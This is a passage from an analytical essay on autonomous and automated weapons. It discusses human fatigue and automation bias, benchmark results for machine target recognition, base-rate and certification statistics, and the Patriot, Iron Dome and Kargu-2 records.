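If a third of the troops were very angry, though, an overall mistreatment rate of 10 percent would consist of 15 percent among the angry and 7.5 percent among the rest. Even if anger caused the whole difference, removing it would lower the overall rate only to 7.5 percent, leaving three-quarters of the mistreatment. Training can also change behaviour. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* cites a study in which ethics lessons during a deployment, using short case stories and discussions led by the troops' own leaders, reduced the unethical behaviour that the troops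 reported.

### Whether fear and fatigue also save lives

In *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?*, Salinas (2024) argues that humanity may come to miss fear and fatigue. Salinas, a US Army officer who led soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq, writes that people freeze, attacks stall, and defenders surrender long before they have lost the means to fight. Machines would keep advancing past the wrecks of other machines. A dictator who used them wouldn't have to worry that his forces might hesitate to kill protesters.

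Salinas relies on experience and history rather than data, and the experiments don't suggest that fatigue restrains the individual shooter. Head's soldiers failed to shoot at 7 percent of real targets after the tiring task, compared with 6 percent after the film, while their wrong shots rose by half. Scullin's sleepy participants were more ready to shoot. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites a review in which 25 of 32 studies linked lost sleep to riskier decisions, although the tests included tasks like pumping up a virtual balloon for a reward.

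Fatigue does restrain the army as a whole. Miller and colleagues describe a nine-day field exercise in which a platoon that got no sleep was militarily ineffective after 48 hours. In another platoon, which got an hour and a half a night, only half the soldiers finished. Machines would need only fuel and repairs. Salinas is therefore most persuasive on the third premise, about total harm, because a force that doesn't have to stop for sleep could fight more engagements.

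Hesitation at the moment of firing is harder to judge. *Shoot or Don't Shoot* cites a finding that Norwegian police in real confrontations tended to hold fire until the threat became an actual attack, at some risk to themselves. This reluctance protects innocent people, and designers could imitate it in a machine by setting a high threshold for firing. A soldier who freezes, by contrast, does not fire even at enemies and may get his comrades killed.

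### A person with a machine's advice

A commander can take advice from a machine without handing over the decision. People can accept such advice without enough checking, which is called automation bias, or reject it when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion. Patriot crews who trusted their system's labels are the usual example of automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives Iran Air 655 as an example of aversion. However, the Navy's investigators described a crew that misreported correct data, which isn't quite the same as rejecting advice.

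Kahn and colleagues ran the experiment closest to air defence. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets had seven or ten seconds to label each picture of an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail. An AI or a human analyst then usually recommended an answer, and the cadets could change theirs. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, also young and university-educated, who had done the same test in 2022.

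On the easier pictures, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the public in 9.0 percent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent. The public had more reason to defer, since they had got only 52 percent right in practice, barely better than guessing, compared with the cadets' 77 percent. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. It may reflect the cadets' military training or the three years between the two tests, during which AI became far more familiar.

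The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-calibrated trust, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate in the experiment, so the cadets were trusting a label. An armed force that oversold its software could mislead them in the same way.

The experiment's figures for aversion are probably misleadingly high. The researchers counted cadets as rejecting correct advice in 44 percent of trials and the public in 45 percent. The number of trials suggests that these figures include every easier picture with AI advice, even those where the advice agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was already right and didn't switch would then count as having rejected correct advice.

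About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, should have had correct advice, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of them. If their first answer was right 77 percent of the time, as in practice, that would account for about 199 of the 229. In the 59 trials where they began with a wrong answer, they therefore rejected correct advice about 30 times, or half. By the same rough reasoning, wrong advice led them to abandon a right answer about one time in ten.

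Kahn and colleagues didn't compare the pair with a person or a machine working alone, but these rates allow an estimate. Let *a* be the person's accuracy, *m* the machine's, *s* the chance that the person accepts a right correction, and *g* the chance that the person gives way to a wrong one. If the two make their mistakes independently, the pair is right with probability

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *m* × *s* − *a* × (1 − *m*) × *g*.

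The middle term is what the person gains from good advice, and the last is what the person loses from bad advice. The table assumes that the person is right 80 percent of the time without advice and accepts one in ten wrong corrections.

| Machine alone | Pair, if the person accepts half of right corrections | Pair, if the person accepts nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| 80% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
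| 90% | 88.2% | 95.4% |
| 99% | 89.8% | 97.7% |

A person and a machine together do better than either alone when they are about equally good. Once the machine is much better, most of the answers the person overrules are right, and the pair does worse than the machine alone. This is the strongest experimental reason to think that human approval could someday cause more deaths. But a machine that scores 99 percent in tests might score only 60 percent against an enemy who has learned to deceive it. The pair would then still get more than 80 percent right, as the top row shows.

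Real human-machine pairs may do worse than the table suggests. If the person and the machine both misread a blurred picture, their mistakes aren't independent and advice helps less. People may also check a machine's advice less as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with advice that was always highly accurate than with advice of varying quality. The cadets in their own experiment saw advice that was wrong half the time. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine gave no warning.

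Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine tested online pieceworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on their own kind of work, and the studies that did find bias in experts found much less of it. A radar operator resembles the experts more than the pieceworkers, though fatigue may weaken that resemblance by the end of a nine-hour watch.

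The outcome also depends on what the person is allowed to do. If a machine proposes attacks and a person can only block them, the pair can't attack more friendly aircraft than the machine would alone. If the machine would attack 20 of every 1,000 friendly aircraft, a supervisor who blocks half of those attacks reduces the number to 10, and one who blocks a tenth reduces it to 18. The supervisor will also block some attacks on real enemies, which is a much bigger problem for a ship under missile attack than for a drone crew watching a parked truck.

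## Tests of machine target recognition, and what they can prove

A supervisor who blocks half of a machine's wrongful attacks lets the other half through, so the machine's own error rate matters a great deal. Engineers can measure that rate on recorded images far more easily than anyone can measure the error rate of soldiers at war. Most published tests use public data and openly available software. Armed forces may have better systems, trained on secret images, but they rarely publish the results.

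### From an image to a decision

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of work on imaging radar, divides recognition into detection, which finds the places in a large image where a target might be, and classification, which identifies each object.

In most current systems, a neural network does both. It passes the image, as a grid of brightness values, through many layers of arithmetic. Developers have adjusted the settings of those layers on thousands of labelled examples until the output matched the labels. For each object, the network produces a score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 for "tank" means an 80 percent chance that the object is a tank only if someone has checked, in similar conditions, that about 80 percent of the objects with that score are tanks.

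The machine labels an object as a target if its score is above a threshold that someone has set. Real targets and harmless objects produce overlapping ranges of scores, so some of each will fall on the wrong side of any threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but also raises the false alarm rate, the share of non-targets that the machine labels as targets.

Suppose the scores of harmless objects and of targets form two bell curves of equal width, with centres three standard deviations apart. The designer can then choose among results like these:

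| Threshold (standard deviations above the centre for harmless objects) | Targets missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 25% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.67 | 1% | 25% |

No threshold gives 1 percent in both columns. Reaching 1 percent in both would require the centres to be about 4.65 standard deviations apart, and only a better sensor or a better network can move them.

In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) found a similar tradeoff between missed drones and false detections among seven networks they trained to spot drones in thermal images. One network missed 42 percent of the drones, and 37 percent of its detections were false. Another missed 54 percent, but only 3 percent of its detections were false. These figures are for individual video frames. A system that follows an object through many frames gets more chances to find it.

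### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

Imaging radar works at night and through cloud, which makes it attractive for finding vehicles. For more than 25 years, the standard test has been MSTAR, an American collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Neural networks now identify the vehicle correctly in about 99 percent of the images.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, got 99.1 percent accuracy with a modern network, then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network trained on these images still named the missing vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It had learned to recognise the ground around each vehicle, which was similar in the training and test images. A network that saw only the vehicle scored 98.5 percent, so the vehicle did contain enough information.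 But the ordinary score doesn't distinguish a network that uses the vehicle from one that uses the ground.

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a newer collection of radar images, shows the problem more clearly. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. When the training and test images had the same mix of conditions, the best network identified 96.4 percent correctly. When the networks were trained on open ground and tested on cities, factories and woodland, the best got 33.6 percent. Training at one downward viewing angle and testing at others gave 43.1 percent at best, and training on one side of the vehicles and testing on the other sides gave 29 percent.

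Shaya's network scored 96.8 percent on familiar scenes and 22.8 percent on new ones. Hiding the background raised the score on new scenes to 30.8 percent, so the background had caused some of the errors, but most of the loss remained. Liu and colleagues point out that buildings and trees can hide part of a vehicle or add their own radar echoes.

The networks in these tests had to pick the exact type out of 40. Telling a car from a tank is easier, so a score of 23 percent doesn't mean a machine would mistake three-quarters of cars for military targets.

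Another of Shaya's experiments produced errors more like those that could cause a wrongful engagement. The network trained on 30 vehicle types seen from both a shallow and a steep angle, and on ten types seen only from the shallow one. It was then tested on all of them from the steep angle. It correctly identified 9 percent of the vehicles from those ten types and misidentified 89.5 percent as one of the other 30 types. When it had trained on no steep views of any type, it got 22.4 percent right, so adding steep views of the 30 types had made it worse at recognizing the other ten.

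A network that must choose from a fixed list can't label an object "something else" unless its designers add that option. If a military library contains every enemy armoured vehicle but few farm machines, the network could label an unusual harvester as an enemy vehicle, possibly with a high score.

### New places, darkness and disguise

Cameras have similar difficulties. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested publicly available networks on military footage from France and Norway that could not have been in their training data. They measured average precision, which combines the share of real objects a network finds with the share of its detections that are correct, across all confidence thresholds. On footage taken from the air, the best network scored about 27 percent. On small objects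 in that footage, no network reached 10 percent on a stricter version of the measure, which requires more exact outlines.

Some of these errors would hardly matter in combat. For instance, a network lost marks when its outline of a tank left out the gun barrel. None of the networks had been trained on military images, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still essential. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a purpose-built system could do. But the test was also lenient in one important way. It put military and civilian vehicles in a single class, so even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that a network could tell a tank from a bus.

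Results for aircraft look better. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) reports high accuracy for a small network that distinguished aircraft types such as the F-16, the B-52 and the C-130 from overhead. Some of its apparent false alarms were real aircraft that the people labelling the images had missed, so labelling errors limit how precisely anyone can measure a good system's accuracy. Recognising an aircraft's type also doesn't establish whose it is. Even after correctly recognising an F/A-18 over the Red Sea, a network would have needed the further information that only one side there flew them.

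Detectors that look for vehicles from the air perform worse in a new region because the roads, lighting and vehicles differ. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), from a project that included the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that adapting detectors to new areas improved average precision by 4 to 23 percent over training on the original area alone. An armed force could do the same if it had suitable pictures of the new area before the fighting started.

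*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) notes that developers build and test most camera systems for spotting drones in clear conditions. Even in clear weather, detection depends on the background. The more cautious of Lenhard and colleagues' two networks missed 12 percent of drones over water and 68 percent in urban scenes. It missed 65 percent of drones that were about as warm as their surroundings, compared with 38 percent of others. When the researchers trained the same design on other collections of thermal images, up to 76 percent of its detections were false. It also repeatedly labelled aircraft as drones, which is the most worrying of these errors because an aircraft may have people in it.

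Networks that search for people in ordinary camera images can fail almost entirely in the dark. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three networks that search for lost people in drone photographs. They set each network's threshold on clear daytime images and kept it fixed, as a crew in the field would have to. In one of the two photo collections, heavy rain made the networks miss at most 11 percent of the people they found without it. When the testers darkened the images to a dim dusk, none of the networks found anyone. In 300 real night photographs, 2 of the 759 people were found. Extra training on darkened images improved detection in other darkened images but not in the real night photographs.

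An armed force could use the same kind of software to check for civilians before a strike, probably with thermal cameras, which work much better at night. But a network that fails to detect people gives the same result as one looking at an empty street. Crews already fail to notice many civilians near their targets, and they could overlook more if they trusted a check that can fail without warning.

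Camouflage reduces accuracy too, and retraining recovers part of the loss. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a network on ordinary photographs of 15 military vehicles. Its average precision was 86.6 percent on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 percent on vehicles with it. The researchers then used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, which raised the score to 69.9 percent and recovered a little under half of the loss. The pictures were mostly close-ups from the ground, in which the vehicle was still easy to find, but the network had trouble telling similar vehicles apart.

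An enemy may also try to deceive the machine. The review of radar recognition includes deliberate interference among the conditions that a system must withstand. Deception can make the machine miss a real target, or mistake something harmless for a target and waste a missile or kill civilians. People fall for tricks too, but they don't all fall for the same one. Every copy of a program has the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one copy may work on all of them until the developers respond.

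### The overturned bus

Missy Cummings's 2019 article in Technology and Society described a deep-learning program of the time that recognised a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in their normal positions but mislabelled them in unusual ones, such as when the bus was on its side. Cummings pointed out that drivers rarely meet an overturned bus, but such sights are typical of a battlefield.

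Machines have improved a great deal since then. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and machines computer-made pictures of rotated objects and offered two possible names for each, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. The best of five networks built only for vision scored 70.1 percent. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose text-and-image model from Google, scored 97.7 percent. People with unlimited viewing time scored 98.9 percent.

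The Claude and GPT-4 models in the same test did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, so the success was then limited to one company. But all of these models are now old, and the bus is no longer good evidence that machines can't recognize objects at odd angles. The researchers made the test harder for machines by choosing nearly half of the rotated pictures from ones that another network had failed on. The test was also easier in some ways, because the objects had no background and there were only two answers to choose from.

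However, a weapon might not carry a model of that kind. Small drones need fast, compact software, and the drone detectors that Lenhard and colleagues tested in 2026 are networks built only for vision. Sending pictures to a larger model elsewhere requires a data link, which an enemy may jam.

### When half of the alarms are wrong

Even a very accurate machine can be wrong about much of what it flags. Suppose 1,000 objects pass in front of a sensor and 10 of them are hostile. A machine catches 99 percent of the hostile objects with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, while a person catches 95 percent with a false alarm rate of 2 percent.

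| | Hostile objects flagged | Harmless objects flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| Person | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |

The machine does better than humans in every column, detecting slightly more enemies and flagging half as many harmless objects. But if it fired at everything it flagged, half of its targets would be harmless.

This happens because there are 99 harmless objects for every hostile one, so 1 percent of the harmless objects is as many as 99 percent of the hostile ones. If *b* is the share of objects that are hostile, *h* the share of hostile objects that the machine catches and *f* its false alarm rate, the share of its flags that are right is

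*b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

The result depends heavily on *b*, which is a property of the place, not the machine. If 100 of the 1,000 objects were hostile, only 8 percent of this machine's flags would be wrong, but if just one were hostile, 91 percent would be. In an exercise where half of the objects are targets, about 1 percent of its flags would be wrong, and it would look ready for service. Over a city, most of the same software's flags might be wrong. During a missile attack on a ship far out at sea, most of the fast objects approaching it may well be hostile, which is one reason that automatic fire is easier to justify there.

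If 10 of 1,000 objects are hostile, the machine would need a false alarm rate of about 0.11 percent, one-ninth of its current rate, for only one in ten of its flags to be wrong. Raising the threshold for flagging an object could achieve that, but the machine would then miss more hostile objects.

A flag that is right half the time barely justifies firing if killing a friend and missing an enemy are equally bad. If killing a friend is much worse, the flag is only a reason to look again. A second check with the same accuracy would leave 9.8 hostile objects and only 0.1 harmless ones, if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Two networks that have both learned to recognise the ground would not make independent mistakes.

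### Better than whom

The base-rate example took the person's figures as given. In a real test, someone has to choose which people to measure and under what conditions, and that choice can decide the outcome. When Ollikka and colleagues let people look at each picture for as long as they wanted, they took about two seconds and did far better than the vision-only networks. When the pictures appeared for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, people's scores fell towards those of the networks. Similarly, a machine could have beaten the mentally tired infantrymen in the live-fire experiment but lost to the same men when they were fresh.

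A reasonable rule is to compare the machine with the best alternative the armed force could actually use. A tired soldier is a fair comparator if he is alone at an outpost and nobody can relieve him. If a commander could change the watch every four hours, the machine should have to beat a rested crew, because a new rota would also solve the problem of fatigue. Recognition software that is good enough to fire a weapon is usually good enough to advise the person who fires it, so whenever there is time to take advice, the machine should be compared with a person who has its advice.

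The people in the test also need the information they would have in the field. An air defence crew has radio traffic, flight schedules and a sense of what has been happening that night. A test that uses only pictures removes all this and measures just one part of the decision.

Testers then have to weigh missed targets against false detections. The weights don't matter in the base-rate example, because the machine beats the person on both kinds of error, but real systems seldom do. For every 1,000 drones in view, the first of Lenhard and colleagues' two networks would find 581 and raise about 337 false detections, while the second would find 463 and raise about 14. The first finds 118 more drones but raises 323 more false detections, so it is the better choice only if missing a drone is at least 2.7 times as bad as a false detection. That trade might be acceptable at a guard post where an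 alarm only wakes someone up, but unacceptable for a gun that fires by itself near an airport.

An overall error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose the 990 harmless objects in the example are 960 ordinary trucks and 30 school buses. A machine that wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the trucks and 17 percent of the buses has an overall false alarm rate of 1 percent, the same as that of a machine that wrongly flags 1 percent of each.

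### What a certificate would have to cover

In Technology and Society, Cummings proposed replacing the demand for "meaningful human control" with a demand for two layers of human certification. At the strategic layer, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. At the design layer, rigorous tests must show that the weapon performs better than people would in similar circumstances and is well protected against hacking. The tests would follow international standards that did not yet exist.

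The proposal puts human judgement where there is time for it. It also has a requirement that Cummings admitted engineers couldn't yet meet. They didn't know how to predict when a vision system would misidentify an object, or how to test for the errors it might make.

The recent results suggest that any certificate would have to be narrow. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stop Saying "AI"* that people can rarely judge from a military system alone whether its use would be permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more. A certificate would need to name the software version, the sensor, the kinds of target, the terrain and the weather. A commander could learn little from a certificate earned on bare soil about how the machine would perform in a city.

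Software can enforce some of these limits. In one of Shaya's experiments, accuracy fell from 57 to 26 percent as the gap between the viewing angle and the nearest angle in the training data grew from 15 to 45 degrees. A radar's operators know its viewing angle, so Shaya suggests that the software should measure this gap and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This doesn't require improving the network. It is much harder to write a similar rule for an unfamiliar street or a new disguise, because no instrument measures how unfamiliar a scene is.

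### Three thousand trials without a mistake

Suppose a machine goes through a series of tests without one wrongful engagement. How low must its real failure rate be?

If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual convention, testers rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that they can't rule out is the one for which

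(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300.

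The shootdown investigations did not establish how often a machine would attack the friendly aircraft that crews spared. Showing that it would do so less than 0.4 percent of the time, the limit in the earlier example, would take about 750 trials without an attack, each with a friendly aircraft that looked suspicious to an experienced crew.

Showing that a machine is better than people requires testing the people too. If people's false alarm rate is 2 percent and the machine's is 1 percent, testers need roughly 2,300 harmless objects for each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the same 5 percent standard. They can use fewer if the people and the machine judge the same objects. Even a low, proven rate can produce many false alarms. A machine with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 that examines 10,000 harmless objects a day will wrongly flag ten a day on average.

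The rule applies only to independent trials. Liezenga and colleagues' footage contains 3,316 frames, which would give a bound of about 0.09 percent if the frames were independent and a machine made no mistakes on them. But the frames come from only 80 videos, and a machine that recognises or misses a truck in one frame will probably do the same a moment later. Counting each video as one trial gives a bound of 3/80, or almost 4 percent. The right figure lies between the two, and is closer to 4 percent the more alike the frames within each video are.

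### An enemy and a program that both change

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that encounters in war come from the same pool as those in the test, but an enemy has good reason to make them different.

Suppose a machine has passed its 3,000 trials and really does fail only once in 1,000 encounters of the kind it was tested on. The enemy then introduces a disguise that makes it fail 20 percent of the time. If the disguise appears in 1 percent of encounters, the overall failure rate is

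0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.003,

or three times the certified limit. Once the enemy notices that the disguise works, it will use it more often. At 10 percent of encounters, the failure rate is about 2 percent, roughly 20 times the limit. More trials of the old kind would not have revealed this.

Developers can respond by retraining the software, but a clean test record applies only to the version tested. An update that fixes one weakness may create another. When Liezenga and colleagues retrained one of the best networks on pictures taken from drones, its average precision rose from 18.7 to 25.8 percent on pictures taken from the air but fell from 29.7 to 21.9 percent on pictures taken from the ground. The version of Stein and colleagues' network that did best against one kind of camouflage did worse against camouflage overall than the version trained for general use.

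A force that updated its weapons every month would need 36,000 new trials a year to keep showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. It could replay recorded encounters to each new version with little effort, and that would catch many accidental changes. But the recordings contain only what the enemy did in the past, and developers who keep adjusting the software until it passes will fit it to those recordings. Simulated encounters could fill some of the gaps, though Shaya notes that simulated radar images still differ from real ones.

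Human crews also change, and new watch officers don't have to pass 3,000 trials, but officers don't all share the same weakness. The force could freeze the program to keep its certificate valid, but the enemy would then have longer to find any mistake that testing missed.

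## The record of automated weapons in use

Before the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, testers had found that the Patriot missile system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, nobody had corrected the problem or covered it in crews' training. Within two weeks of the invasion, Patriots had shot down two allied jets and killed three airmen.

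A Patriot battery can operate in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it.

### The Tornado

Late on March 22, Greenwich time, a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

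The British board of inquiry found many contributing causes, which the Ministry of Defence summarised in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't reveal. The battery could also have checked a simpler, unencrypted code that every coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded those codes, possibly because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and had little idea what else was in the sky.

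The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their drills had not focused on false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But if the missile had been real, it would have been aimed at them, so waiting would have been dangerous. The American investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

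A person decided to fire, but almost everything that person knew about the target came from the machine. Requiring human approval could have saved the Tornado only if the crew operating the weapon had had another source of information or a reason to doubt how the machine had classified the aircraft.

### The F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile. No one was killed.

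After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains how this precaution went wrong.

On April 2, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back from a bombing mission over Baghdad, past Patriot batteries near Karbala. The crew of an E-3 radar aircraft had identified the jets as friendly, but the Patriot units listed them as unknown and didn't match their own tracks with the E-3's. The Patriot system then reported a ballistic missile heading for the area it defended. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare for a shot. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the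 first available launcher fired within seconds and killed the pilot of the leading jet.

It isn't entirely clear what the system had detected. CNA says it misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. Hawley says radar interference created a track where there was no missile, and the interceptor, searching with its own seeker, found the F/A-18 instead. Ding describes how Patriot radars close together could create such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. According to a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database, operators at two batteries and a command centre all took the jet for a missile, so adding people who relied on the same system had not helped.

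The officer formally held weapons release authority but used it without realising he was doing so. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he didn't abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. CNA also points to human errors, noting that the officer had not examined the track before giving the order and that planners had not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

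### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed three main weaknesses. The encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships didn't share and match their tracks well enough. Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

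As with recognition software, the share of wrongful engagements depends on the base rate, here the number of real missiles. Patriot's two wrongful shootdowns were about one in 20,000 of the 41,000 flights, but they were two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, because it had only nine real missiles to shoot at. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2 percent of engagements. Ding counts three out of 12 because he includes the F-16 case, which is excluded here because a pilot fired on a Patriot.

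A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the engagement logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A low threshold for firing makes sense there, because missing a nuclear warhead would do so much harm and friendly aircraft are unlikely to fly that high. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners and allied jets. Hawley's early studies found its automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. That caution faded after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot in automatic mode seemed to have succeeded against Iraqi Scud missiles.

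### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get approval, so the restriction largely took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

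The British board recommended, among other things, research into IFF failures and closer coordination of airspace. The senior officer who reviewed its work added that crews should test their IFF with a controller after take-off, and that cockpit warnings should cover every kind of IFF failure. The US Army added checks on firing decisions, put cases like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews to question the system's labels. But it didn't lengthen training much, and it continued to move operators to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

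The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but Hawley's experience suggests that this isn't enough. He quotes a general who described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then taking over immediately. Hawley argues that if the crew lacks the training to overrule the machine, the system is in practice fully automatic.

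He doesn't conclude that people should make every decision. When dozens of ballistic missiles arrive at once, a crew that approves each shot may let some through. He would let trust in the machine grow with experience of particular situations, and would train crews on difficult cases instead of rote drills. Ding puts more of the blame on procurement. The Army and Patriot's manufacturer set the requirements first and didn't test whether crews could cope until near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design.

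### Success against missiles and rockets

In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one. An older type of interceptor made most of them; the newest made two, according to the Arms Control Association. But nine out of nine is a short record, and by the 5 percent convention used for software tests, it can't rule out a true success rate as low as 72 percent. The missiles were also slower than the Scuds of 1991 and didn't break up in flight as those had.

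The 1991 record is much more doubtful. The Army at first claimed that Patriot had stopped about 80 percent of the Scuds it engaged over Saudi Arabia and 50 percent over Israel, but later lowered both figures. The General Accounting Office, the US government's auditor, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. A destroyed warhead is hard to tell from a missile that broke up by itself, and an army with a new weapon has a motive to count unclear cases as successes.

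A software fault also contributed to the worst loss of that war for American forces. On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office's investigation, which Ding cites, found that the Patriot battery there had been running for about 100 hours. Its clock counted tenths of a second, and a rounding error lost about 0.000000095 seconds at each count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the clock was off by

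3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours, and its clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for the incoming missile in the wrong place and the battery never fired. The error grew the longer the system ran, which complicates the argument, often made by supporters of autonomous weapons, that machines don't get tired. Restarting the system would have corrected the clock.

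Israel's Iron Dome defends against short-range rockets. Its software predicts where each rocket will land, so defenders can ignore those heading for open ground. The Israeli military reported a success rate of about 90 percent in the 2014 Gaza war. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had also challenged the Patriot claims, argued from videos of the intercepts that the true rate might be 5 percent or lower. Few people died from rockets in Israel, but warning sirens and shelters also saved lives, so the low death toll doesn't show which estimate is right.

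Even an undisputed interception rate mostly measures how often interceptors hit. Nobody is aboard a rocket, so a needless shot usually wastes an interceptor and does little other harm, apart from the danger of falling debris. Missile and rocket defence is therefore good evidence for giving machines authority where they can act faster than people and a wrong shot is unlikely to kill anyone, but much weaker evidence about targets that may have people in or near them.

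### Libya

In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts suggested that autonomous weapons had attacked people during Libya's civil war. According to the panel's account, reproduced in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Kargu-2 is a small, four-rotor Turkish drone that dives into its target. The panel said that such weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

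Many headlines claimed more than that. The word "or" leaves open which weapons carried out the attacks. Elsewhere, the panel says that Haftar's forces suffered significant casualties, but it attributes them to piloted drones and autonomous weapons together. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel doesn't say for certain that autonomous weapons killed anyone.

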